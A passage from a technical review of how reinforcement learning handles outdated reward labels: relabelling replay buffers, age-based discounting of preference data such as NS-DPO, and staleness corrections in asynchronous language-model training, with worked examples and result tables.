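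The result is a little surprising because random behaviour earns close to zero on this task. Muslimani and Taylor suggest that the small error in the labels persists, whereas relabelling may reduce it over time. Alternatively, the learned reward may have been on a slightly different scale from the true one. The zeros could then conflict with the scores of similar new records even if they were close to the true rewards.

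### A steadier reward model

Relabelling keeps the buffer consistent, but every label can change at once. If the reward model varies a lot between updates, the agent has to keep relearning its value estimates. A more stable reward model would reduce this relearning.

In PEBBLE, the reward model trains only on the clips that the teacher has compared, yet it must score everything in the buffer. REED, which Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) present in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, adds a second training task that needs no teacher. Before each round of comparisons, part of the reward network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, using all the agent's transitions. Metcalf and colleagues expected that training on all this experience would make the model's reward estimates more stable during training.

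With 50 comparisons on a walking task, PEBBLE achieved 21% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, while its two REED versions achieved 62% and 66%. Across five tasks and two amounts of feedback, the more robust REED version raised the average from 46% to 64%. The other version failed on two object-handling tasks, where successive observations were so similar that the network learned to give every state the same representation.

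These gains fit the idea that stability helps, but a higher return could also come from a reward that is more accurate from the start. Metcalf and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The changed network architecture didn't account for the improvement, and a different extra task, based on altered images, helped little when comparisons were scarce.

### Starting a new reward with an old buffer

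In the systems described so far, the agent keeps training while its reward model changes. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) start a new agent for each new reward but let it learn from its predecessor's experience. A language model writes ten reward functions for the racing game, and the system trains agents on up to five of them. A second model, which can also process video, compares the agents and chooses the best. The language model then revises that agent's reward function using comments from a person, and the cycle repeats.

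Each new agent starts with an untrained network. From the second cycle on, it has its own replay buffer, with room for a million transitions, and a secondary buffer with 100,000 transitions from the previous winner. The sampling ratio for the secondary buffer is 0.2, which presumably means that one draw in five comes from it.

Ma and colleagues present this reuse as a way to speed up learning, but in describing the training step they don't mention rescoring the old transitions under the new reward. Rescoring should be possible if the buffer stores the current observation, the previous one and the track, because the rewards are Python functions of these. The agents learn from seven-step returns, so correcting one return would mean rescoring all seven steps.

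If the old labels did stay, they would behave differently from those in a FIFO buffer. The learner would draw from the secondary buffer at the same rate throughout training, so the old labels would never fade out simply because of their age. For an action that makes up a fraction $\mu_{\text{old}}$ of the old buffer and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ of the new one, the share of old labels would be

$$\frac{0.2\,\mu_{\text{old}}}{0.2\,\mu_{\text{old}} + 0.8\,\mu_{\text{new}}} .$$

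Old labels make up 20% of an action's labels if the action is equally common in the old and new buffers, and 71% if it is ten times as common in the old one. The old reward would therefore have most influence on actions that the new agent has mostly stopped taking, and very little in situations that only the new agent reaches.

For each of five reward functions, Ma and colleagues trained one agent with the secondary buffer and one without it. The buffer helped considerably early in training, but in the end the agents behaved similarly. The labels may have been fresh, or the old and new rewards may have been too similar for stale labels to matter, since the language model was instructed to make only limited changes in each cycle. The result is reassuring about reuse across small revisions, but we can't infer that stale labels would be harmless after a large one.

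The final agents in the main experiment, some of which beat a champion-level racing agent, trained without the secondary buffer. They trained for 1,500 epochs, five times as long as the agents in the intermediate cycles, so a faster start mattered much less.

### What remains after the labels are correct

Relabelling changes the stored rewards but not the stored behaviour. Right after PEBBLE's last feedback session on Quadruped-walk, about half of the buffer comes from the first 200,000 steps, when the agent was trained on the first ten or so reward models. The new labels are correct for this behaviour, but the learner still draws about half its samples from it.

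More seriously, relabelling can't fill gaps in the data, such as the delivery robot's lack of corridor trips. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, agents trained from preferences alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even though every label they used was fresh. Both games require long exploration before anything good happens. Agents that also had human demonstrations in their buffers did make progress. They were trained to imitate the demonstrations as well as learn values from them, so coverage wasn't the only difference, but fresh labels alone were clearly not enough.

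PEBBLE's exploration phase partly addresses this problem by filling the buffer with varied behaviour before the first reward model exists. This helps most if the agent happens to visit states to which later reward models assign high reward.

Relabelling also leaves the agent's value estimates unchanged, so each target still includes a next-state value learned under earlier rewards. To keep training stable, most agents take this value from a *target network*, a delayed copy of the main one. Ibarz and colleagues refreshed the copy every 8,000 steps. If a new reward model changes the reward for an event 30 steps ahead, one-step targets carry the change back one step per refresh, so it takes 240,000 steps to reach the current state's value. With three-step targets it takes 80,000. Their agent used a mixture of both, and the reward model changed every 100,000 steps, so some values may have been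 out of date almost permanently. Neural networks generalise between states, which can make the change spread faster.

The delay is shorter in PEBBLE. Its target network moves 0.5% of the way towards the main network every two updates, a lag of about 400 updates. At one update per step, a change in reward 30 steps ahead would take around 12,000 training steps to reach a state's value estimate, less than the 20,000 between sessions. The policy network also needs time to adjust, since it learns from the critic.

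### When the new reward model is wrong

After relabelling, every record depends on one model. If that model is wrong about old behaviour, relabelling replaces correct scores with incorrect ones.

Relabelling only helps if the new labels are better than the old ones, and Muslimani and Taylor show how they might not be. When they gave SDP transitions from a fully trained agent instead of a random one and again labelled them all zero, the method failed. SDP normally relabels its buffer, but here the reward model had learned from the false zeros, so its new scores could repeat the error.

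The teacher's labelling mistakes can also hurt performance. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human annotators mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the comparisons. This made little difference in most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that a reward model may infer preferences poorly if it doesn't account for its teacher's irrationality or biases.

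A mixed buffer would have one small benefit if successive reward models made independent errors, because averaging their labels would cancel some of the noise, much as RDA2C averages noisy advantages. Relabelling loses this benefit. PEBBLE recovers some of it by averaging three current reward networks trained on the same comparisons. This seems a better way to reduce noise because it doesn't reintroduce superseded rewards. But neither average can remove an error that all the models share.

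### What relabelling costs

Ibarz and colleagues score each record when the learner draws it, and Lee and colleagues score the whole buffer when the model changes. Which is cheaper depends on how often the learner uses the data. If the buffer holds $N$ records and the learner makes $U$ updates with batches of $B$ between reward changes, relabelling everything is cheaper when

$$N < U B .$$

For PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk, $N$ is about 400,000 at the last session. With a batch size of 1,024 and one update per step, the learner draws about 20 million records between sessions, so relabelling the buffer takes about a fiftieth of the work of scoring each record when it is drawn. Ibarz and colleagues' agent drew only 800,000 records between reward changes from a buffer of a million, so the two approaches would have taken about the same amount of work. A system could also store the reward version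 with each label and rescore a record only when the learner draws it and its version is out of date. It would then score each record at most once per reward model, and only if the learner uses it.

Relabelling takes little compute for these agents because their reward models are small networks. Larger graders take more compute, and rescoring stored language-model responses may require another large model to reread all of them. A human rater would need to watch every old episode.

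Sometimes old records can't be rescored, because the delivery robot never recorded the penalised quantity or because its reward was a recipient's rating. Christiano and colleagues point out that when an agent sees only part of its environment, the reward might have to depend on the whole sequence of observations. A buffer of separate transitions doesn't preserve that sequence, so the new reward model would lack the input it needs. A developer who expects the reward to change should therefore store the full episode, the raw measurements and the reward version, even if the agent doesn't need them for learning. Without them, the developer can only discard the old records, reduce their influence or give the network an input that identifies which reward each record came from.

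## Discounting old data: how fast a learner should forget

When nobody can rescore old records, a learner can still give them less weight based only on their age. But age is an imperfect guide to whether a label is still right, and the more a learner discounts its old records, the less data it effectively has.

### NS-DPO: an exponential weight on preference labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It infers a reward from how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If someone preferred response $a$ to $a'$ for prompt $x$, the model's reward gap for that pair is

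$$h = \tau\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'\mid x)} ,$$

where $\tau$ controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. DPO minimises the sum of $-\log\sigma(h)$ over all pairs, with $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. This is the same Bradley–Terry model that PEBBLE uses.

PEBBLE's comparisons stayed valid because its teacher's preferences never changed. If people's preferences do change, the comparisons themselves become outdated labels, and a reward model trained on them can't correct them. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, address this with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that shrinks with age:

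$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(h_i) .$$

Here $t_i$ is the time step of label $i$, $T$ is the current time step, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label from the current step has weight 1, one from ten steps earlier 0.60, and one from 50 steps earlier 0.08.

Suppose people used to prefer response A to response B and now prefer B. If the labels for B have a share $p$ of the total weight, the loss is smallest when the model gives B a preference probability of $p$, so the fitted preference is a weighted average of the old and new labels. For 100 equally large time steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, the averages are as follows.

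| First step with new labels | New share under DPO | New share under NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

In the last row, DPO still prefers A and NS-DPO prefers B. With this discount, from the 14th step after the change onward, the new labels have more than half of the total weight, however long the history before the change. Under ordinary DPO, they would have to outnumber the old labels to have a majority of the weight.

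### What the regret bound assumes

Son and colleagues also prove a bound on NS-DPO's regret, the expected reward that the trained policy loses relative to the best policy for the present reward. With $n$ labels and $d$ features, it is of order

$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4} ,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $B_T$ limits the total distance that the ideal policy's parameters move over the $T$ steps. They may drift steadily or jump.

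The proof covers policies in which a response's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, so it applies to something like the last layer of a language model but not to the whole network. It also assumes that:

- the features and parameters are bounded, and each preference pattern corresponds to one set of parameters;
- the starting model's responses vary along every feature direction;
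- every time step contributes a similar number of labels;
- the developer knows $B_T$ and sets $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$.

Halving the regret here takes sixteen times as many labels, compared with four times for standard methods with a fixed reward, whose regret shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The bound also shrinks only if total drift grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, the guarantee weakens as data accumulate, so it's most useful for drift that eventually slows or stops.

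The weighting scheme comes from work on bandits. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, used it to estimate drifting rewards and derived a total regret bound of order $B_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, found an error in a lemma behind this result, and their corrected proof gives $B_T^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ for the same algorithm. The corrected bound on regret per step scales with $T$ as $T^{-1/4}$, the same dependence on the amount of data as in NS-DPO's bound.

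### Simulated preference drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on a small synthetic problem with 20 labels in each of 100 time steps. The true preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, rotated for the next 33 and then stayed fixed again. They measured accuracy on new pairs labelled with the final preferences. DPO was the least accurate. NS-DPO stayed above 80% for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, although smaller values needed more training steps. The theoretical formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94 here, which is within that range. DPO with a hard window eventually did about as well when the window was 33 steps, but wider windows included conflicting labels, which lowered its accuracy.

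The larger tests fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three datasets with artificial drift.

- **Two countries.** Labels moved gradually from survey opinions in the US to those in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, and DPO scored around 55%.
- **Two reward models.** One reward model labelled the pairs before a change point and another labelled them afterwards. When the models disagreed on most pairs and the change came late, DPO mostly learned the old preferences. NS-DPO stayed above 50% in every condition.
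- **Helpfulness to safety.** Labels switched from preferring the more helpful response to preferring the safer one. NS-DPO's lead grew as the switch moved closer to the present. When the change was gradual instead, it beat DPO by over 10 percentage points.

In the tests with sudden changes, the gap reached about 20 points. It disappeared in the two-reward-model test when the models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. The two methods also performed equally well without drift, even though $\gamma = 0.95$ reduces the effective sample size to about 39 of the 100 time steps. Presumably 10,000 pairs were more than this task needed.

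Son and colleagues also tried a simple form of conditioning, writing the time step into the prompt, but it barely improved on DPO. The test used step 101, which the model had never seen in training, and the number alone gives it little information about what people prefer at that step.

These are good results against DPO, but DPO is a weak baseline when preferences have reversed. The language-model tests did not include a version that dropped the old labels. In the helpfulness test, the experimenters also used the known change point to choose $\gamma$. The results therefore show that discounting works better than ignoring the change, but not that it works better than deleting all data from before a known change point.

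### The bias-variance trade-off

The proof for NS-DPO splits the estimation error into a *learning* error, caused by limited, noisy data, and a *tracking* error, caused by drift. A longer memory reduces the learning error but increases the tracking error. Yang and colleagues give a simpler formula for the same trade-off in their study of replay retention.

Suppose a learner averages $N$ noisy labels to estimate one quantity. Each label has noise variance $\sigma^2$, and a share $\rho$ of them are stale and wrong by $M$ on average. The average is then biased by $\rho M$, and its expected squared error is

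$$\rho^2M^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N} .$$

If the learner uses only the newest $w$ labels, of which a share $\rho_w$ are stale, the error falls by

$$\Delta = (\rho^2-\rho_w^2)M^2 - \sigma^2\left(\frac1w-\frac1N\right) .$$

The first term is the benefit of removing stale labels, and the second is the harm from having fewer labels. The window helps if $\Delta$ is positive.

Take a delivery robot whose recipients rate it out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points. It has 1,000 ratings from one floor, 400 of them from before the people there became harder to please. A window of 100 contains only new ratings. Then

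$$\Delta = 0.16M^2 - 100\,(0.01-0.001) = 0.16M^2 - 0.9 ,$$

so the window helps only if ratings fell by more than about 2.4 points. The expected squared errors for a small and a larger fall are as follows.

| Ratings used | Fall of 1 point | Fall of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.26 | 4.10 |
| Newest 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The 600 since the change | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Knowing the date of the change helps more than any weighting scheme. The best possible weights would put 12% on the old ratings in the first case and under 1% in the second, which reduces the error only slightly below 0.17. A developer who patches a grader knows the date and can discard the older data.

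### When a recent window helped

Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated walker that learned with DreamerV3. One version trained on the whole buffer and another on only the newest 10,000 transitions, about twenty episodes. The table gives the average return over five runs after each change.

| Change | Whole buffer | Newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
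| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Motor strength alternating between full and half | 481 | 290 |

The window's effect depended on the size of the change, as the formula predicts. In a separate set of runs, the window lowered the return by 154 when the motors kept 60% of their strength and raised it by 68 when they kept 50%.

The smaller buffer size alone didn't produce the benefit. After the drop to half strength, a random selection of 10,000 transitions from the whole history scored 128, compared with 220 for the full buffer and 288 for the recent window. Clearing the buffer once, at the moment of the change, scored 425. This keeps all the data recorded since the change and nothing older, like the 600 ratings in the example.

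The benefit was less reliable with another learning algorithm, TD-MPC2. After the loss of a motor, the window raised TD-MPC2's return by only 8, with a standard error of 15.

All these experiments changed the walker's dynamics, not the reward. The formula also applies to a changing reward, because it covers any quantity that a learner estimates from old and new observations, but the break-even point of 50–60% motor strength and the sizes of the gains don't carry over. After a reward change, the old transitions still describe correctly how the walker moves, so deleting them does more harm than it did here. A model-based agent could avoid much of that harm by applying the window only to its reward predictions. LoFo, the buffer with local eviction, does something similar when it blanks an outdated reward but keeps the images and actions.

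### Windows, discounts and biased sampling

A hard window of $w$ steps has an average age of $(w-1)/2$. Exponential discounting over a long history has an average age of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The two are equal when

$$\gamma = \frac{w-1}{w+1} .$$

At this setting, the discounted average is also exactly as noisy as an average of $w$ equally weighted labels. Under steady drift, the two methods therefore have the same lag and noise. For example, $\gamma = 0.95$ matches a window of 39 steps, and both have an average label age of 19 steps.

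They differ after a sudden change.

| Steps since the change | New share, window of 39 | New share, $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 51% | 64% |
| 39 | 100% | 86% |
| 78 | 100% | 98% |

Discounting responds to the reward change sooner than the window does, but takes longer to finish adjusting. In the three-action example, a learner with equal data on every action would prefer the compromise action C from step 10 to step 17 with discounting, and from step 16 to step 23 with the window.

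Recency-biased sampling changes how often the learner draws a record instead of how much each draw counts. If the learner draws records with probability proportional to $\gamma^{\text{age}}$, the average update and the average age are the same as with discounting. Sampling this way uses each batch more efficiently, because a learner that samples uniformly and then discounts draws many records with almost no weight. Some replay buffers for language-model rollouts take a similar approach and lower a rollout's priority as it ages.

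Suppose a sampler instead draws half of each batch from the newest 10,000 transitions and half from a full buffer of a million. The average age of the sampled data falls from about 500,000 steps to 252,500. After a sudden change in reward, the share of post-change data in each batch rises to about half within 10,000 steps, then grows very slowly. The learner in the three-action example would prefer C from about step 8,000 to step 200,000. With uniform sampling it would prefer C from step 400,000 to step 600,000, so biased sampling makes it choose the compromise earlier, but for almost as long.

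### Gradual drift and sudden corrections

Discounting suits gradual drift, where a label's error grows with its age, because it lowers the label's weight smoothly as the label gets older. A correction to a grader makes all earlier labels out of date at once. The last label before the correction is only one step older than the first label after it, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the outdated label still gets 95% as much weight as the current one.

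A smaller $\gamma$ suppresses the old labels faster, but it also suppresses good new ones. In the helpfulness test, Son and colleagues set $\gamma = 1-\ln(100)/(100-t_{\text{cp}})$, where $t_{\text{cp}}$ is the change point. For a change at step 51, this gives about 0.906. The last old labels then get less than 1% of the newest label's weight, but the first new labels get almost as little. As a result, the 50 steps with correct labels have the statistical value of only about 20, whereas discarding the data from before step 51 would have kept the value of all 50.

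Zhao and colleagues compared the schemes on simulated bandits over 50,000 rounds. After sudden changes, a window and periodic restarts both beat discounting, and a learner that restarted exactly at each change did best. Under gradual drift, discounting did best. These results fit the explanation, but the comparison wasn't quite fair, because they used a window of $\tau$ rounds and a discount of $1-1/\tau$, which made the discounted data about twice as old on average. This would make discounting slower to adapt after a jump, and its larger effective sample could help when drift is slow. Russac and colleagues set their parameters the same way and found that windows and discounting performed similarly under both kinds of change.

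Theory doesn't clearly favour either discounting or windows. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* proves that both are close to the best achievable rate when rewards change abruptly at unknown times. The case for a hard cut is strongest when the developer knows when the reward changed.

### Old labels that are still right

A discount based on age reduces the weight of every old label, including the correct ones. If the manager penalises only the lobby, the robot's old records of the stairs lose influence at the same rate as its old records of the lobby. In a table of averages this may do little harm, because an action whose labels are all equally correct keeps the same weighted mean. In a neural network, the old stairs records may have too little weight to offset updates from other data, so the network may forget what it learned from them.

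Discounting can't help the greedy learner find B, because all its labels for B are 0 and any weighted average of them is also 0.

Russac and colleagues tested the effect of discarding or down-weighting old data in a simulation based on online advertising data. Before the reward changed, learners that used all their data equally did better than those that discounted old data or used only a recent window. After 60% of the reward's coefficients changed sign, the learners that did either recovered much faster.

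Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, tested a change that affected only some users. Their learner chose among language-model responses for 1,500 people, and partway through the experiment they reversed the ratings of half of these people. PEARL makes the learner less certain only about the kinds of response for which its predictions have just failed, so it explores those again. It scored 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.616 without this selective step. A version that discounted its confidence uniformly scored no better than 0.616 with a discount of 0.999, and about 0.58 with 0.99. Uniform forgetting was worse than selective forgetting, and at the faster rate it was worse than not forgetting at all. The discount applied to the learner's confidence, which guides exploration, and not to the labels.

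### When an old reward returns

A learner that deletes the labels for an old reward has to learn them again if that reward returns. Suppose the manager applies the lobby penalty only in alternate months. With a discount of 0.95 per day, a label from the last day of one month has 21% of its original weight 30 days later, when the old rule is about to return. The robot has to relearn much of the better route at each switch, even though it has recorded hundreds of relevant trips.

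On the walker with alternating motor strength, the recent window lowered the return by 191, and even clearing the buffer once lowered it by 175 in a separate set of runs. A window twice as large led to a smaller drop. Part of the drop probably came from simply having less data, because the same small window had lowered the return by about as much when nothing changed.

Age is a poor guide to which transitions are stale when conditions alternate. Yang and colleagues measured the probability that a random stale transition is older than a random current one. It was 1 after a permanent change but averaged 0.54 when motor strength alternated, so identifying stale transitions by age was hardly better than choosing at random.

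Discounting can still cope with some periodic changes. In *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026), a discounted learner performed steadily under both gradual and periodic drift. However, the context drifted, not the reward, and the competing methods did not forget old data.

Keeping all the data isn't enough when the reward alternates. The walker may have been able to infer its motor strength from how its body moved, so old and new transitions didn't necessarily conflict. But a robot that can't tell whether the lobby penalty applies would learn the average of the two rewards. If a reward may return, it's therefore better to keep the old records at full weight and condition the network on the reward version.

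## Asynchronous training of language models: what corrections for old rollouts repair

Asynchronous systems for language models usually train on each rollout once or a few times and then discard it, so they hold much less old experience than the buffers discussed so far. Their rollouts are still somewhat out of date when the trainer uses them. Researchers have developed many corrections for this, but nearly all of them account only for the response having been generated by an older policy and leave the response's score unchanged.

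### From prompt to update

In synchronous training, generation hardware can spend most of its time waiting for the longest response to finish. At step 100 of one run in *DORA*, the longest response had 30,720 tokens and the average was 3,536, so a slot generating an average-length response would have been idle for 88.5% of the generation phase.

Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed asynchronous RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in 2024 to overlap generation and training. The workers generate the next batch with the previous step's weights while the trainer learns from the current batch, so the policy lag is one update. If generation takes 60 seconds and training takes 30, a step takes 60 seconds instead of 90. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the main difficulties in making training more asynchronous are keeping it stable and maintaining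 a useful learning signal.

*AReaL* (Fu et al., 2025) removes the batch boundary, so workers generate continuously and the trainer updates the policy whenever it has enough finished responses. A worker can switch to newer weights partway through a response and continue. Fu and colleagues report training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs, with equal or better final performance.

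*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a method that generates rollouts and trains at the same time but stays strictly on-policy, so it has no policy lag. Most systems allow some lag because it makes training faster.

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, describe a typical pipeline:

1. A worker takes a prompt and writes a group of responses with the policy version it has at that moment.
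2. A verifier scores the finished responses.
3. The worker puts the group in a shared buffer, together with the number of the policy version that wrote it.
4. The trainer takes several groups, compares the current policy with the ones that wrote them, updates the policy and publishes the new weights.

A batch for version 8 of the policy might contain one group from version 5 and another from version 7, with lags of 3 and 1.

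*DORA* instead puts finished responses in the queue first and computes their rewards after the trainer takes them out. The order doesn't affect policy lag, but it determines which grader scores a response. Suppose policy version 997 starts a response and finishes it while the trainer is on update 998, and the trainer uses it in update 1,000. The first pipeline scores the response around update 998, and *DORA* scores it at update 1,000. If the grader changes in between, only *DORA* uses the new one. Ant Ling's *AReaL* page lists "streaming generation and reward computation" among the system's features, which suggests that it scores responses as they finish.

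### A bound on policy lag

*DORA* limits policy lag with a simple rule. If $v(\theta)$ is the version number of the policy that the trainer is updating and $v(w_i)$ is the version that wrote response $i$, the system requires

$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K .$$

Within that limit, it trains with GRPO and a separate importance ratio for each token:

$$\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big), \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{w_i}(y_{i,t})} .$$

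The probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens. If an old version of the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current version gives it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, *clipping* stops the trainer from raising the probability further, because the ratio is already above 1.2.

Discarding slow responses would enforce the limit, but those responses often come from the problems where the model has the most left to learn. The DORA system instead keeps several policy versions running at once, so each response can finish under the version that started it. The trainer can't move beyond the limit until it has received every response from the oldest version. With $K = 3$, reward over 100 training steps closely followed that of synchronous training. On 128 GPUs, throughput was 2.12 times as high.

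The system's designers also prove that the worst-case penalty for old data grows at most in proportion to $K$ if each update changes the policy by a limited amount. The proof assumes one reward function for all policy versions, so its guarantee does not cover a change of grader.

In the logs, 58.9% of responses from the current version of the policy were correct, compared with 55.6% from the previous version. This gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty, with differences ranging from −0.6 to +0.3 points across four difficulty bands. Harder problems need longer responses, which are more likely to finish after an update and so count as old. The median old response had 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for the median fresh one.

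The difficulty bands are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are based on each group's own pass rate. Two sets of groups that both passed between 50% and 75% of the time can't differ much in pass rate, whatever caused the original gap. The speed of learning is more convincing evidence. The policy's pass rate rose by only about 0.11 points per update, so one update of lag could explain about a thirtieth of the 3.3-point gap. Difficulty seems very likely to explain most of the rest.

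### Time spent generating and time spent waiting

Li and colleagues distinguish generation lag from waiting lag, as described in the background section. In their unfiltered runs, generation lag stayed fairly stable, but waiting lag grew because workers produced responses faster than the trainer could use them. The average wait equals the number of waiting groups divided by the rate at which the trainer takes them. With 96 groups waiting and 12 used per update, a group waits 8 updates on average. A larger backlog makes the data older without speeding up the trainer.

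When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different caps on policy lag, higher caps slowed early progress, and a cap of 8 slowed it most.

PACE (Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness) discards part of the surplus. If the pool holds $N$ rollouts and the target is $N^{\text{tar}}$, PACE aims to reject a fraction $(N-N^{\text{tar}})/N$ of them, smoothed over time. For example, the fraction is one half when the pool is twice its target size.

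PACE is designed to reject the most outdated rollouts first. It counts waiting lag in full but discounts generation lag if a newer policy would still assign similar probabilities to the early part of the response. Without this discount, it would tend to reject rollouts for hard problems, since these take longest to generate.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, at each method's best evaluation in the first 300 steps.

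| Training | Single-turn reasoning | Reasoning with code tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| PACE, ignoring waiting lag when ranking | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

PACE recovered the lost accuracy and kept nearly all of the speed. A training step took 28 seconds with PACE, 26 without the filter and 97 in synchronous training.

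The split also helps explain the effect of a changed grader. If the grader scores each response when it is finished, the time spent writing adds policy lag but no reward lag. The score can go out of date only while the finished response waits, including any wait for the rest of its group.

### When old data makes training collapse

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained Qwen3-1.7B at several constant lags. Training was stable without lag, but at lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates, the model's performance collapsed around steps 220, 150 and 130, respectively, and never recovered.

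Consecutive gradients became unusually similar before each collapse. Xu and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. It stayed near 0 in synchronous training, but at lag 16 it began to rise around step 80, about 70 steps before the collapse. The researchers argue that gradients from old data don't reflect recent updates and so repeat them, which makes the policy overshoot.

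Their repair, gradient alignment control (GAC), compares each new gradient with the previous one:

- If the similarity is low, the update goes ahead unchanged.
- If it is moderate, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that points along the previous one.
- If it is high, GAC skips the update.

For example, if the similarity is 0.6 and the lower threshold is 0.1, GAC cuts the shared part to a sixth of its size and leaves the rest unchanged.

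Qwen3-8B trained with GAC at a lag of 16 averaged 53.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for ordinary GRPO at the same lag and 53.8% for synchronous GRPO. On three other models, GAC came within half a point of synchronous training. It also remained stable at every lag tested from 4 to 32. These results support the diagnosis, but GAC also shrinks some updates and skips others, so part of the benefit may come from changing the model more slowly.

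### A thousand updates on the same rollouts

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained on much staler rollouts. Their method, μ-GRPO, generates enough rollouts for 1,024 updates, trains on all of them, and then generates the next set. A run of 4,096 updates therefore has only four rounds. Within each round, the lag rises from 0 to 1,023 updates and averages about 512.

Ordinary GRPO did badly with this schedule. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens fell outside the range and stopped contributing, so learning levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

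Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages. Training repeatedly lowers the probability of their tokens, until some token's ratio falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. Most of the damage comes from the tokens after it. Suppose three tokens have ratios of 1, 0.0001 and 0.9. The third ratio looks normal, but the current policy is 10,000 times less likely than the old one to write the text leading up to that token. GRPO uses only the token's own ratio, so it keeps training on a continuation that the policy would almost never reach.

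In an experiment that supports this account, removing only the tokens with tiny ratios did not prevent the collapse, but removing the other tokens that came after the first tiny-ratio token did. μ-GRPO uses the wide clipping range and drops a negative-advantage response if any of its tokens has a ratio below the threshold.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per round | GRPO, 1,024 | μ-GRPO, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
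| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% |

These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, at the checkpoint that scored best on them. μ-GRPO finished training about 1.5 times as fast as GRPO with 4 updates per round. Fresh data still helped somewhat. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 45.7% with a single round of 4,096 updates and 48.0% with four rounds.

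The rollouts also stayed useful in a fully asynchronous test with a maximum lag of 1,024. Accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 47.9% for GRPO with a maximum lag of 4, and training time fell from 22.3 hours to 17.4. The trainer spent 0.6% of its time waiting for rollouts, down from 24.2%.

Several other methods use old data but control how much each response contributes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that at high lag a few responses with very large ratios can dominate an update. They measure this with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted responses that would be equally informative. If seven responses have a weight of 0.1 and one has a weight of 8, the effective sample size is about 1.2. Their method lowers the learning rate when this number falls, and with it training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates.

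He and colleagues limit the average ratio in a group instead of each ratio. If the limit is 1.2 and the ratios are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 6, the average is 2, so their method multiplies all four by 0.6. Dropping the response with the ratio of 6 would also limit the update, but the model would then learn nothing from that response. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation.

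These results don't establish a single maximum tolerable lag. GRPO collapsed at a lag of 8 in one set of experiments but only levelled off at an average lag of about 512 in another. The two sets used different models, clipping ranges and schedules.

### Errors in the comparison itself

Some apparent failures of old data may come from setup errors. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) compared a new method, SAN, with standard corrections for old data. SAN seemed clearly better until Pan reviewed the code and logs line by line and found four problems.

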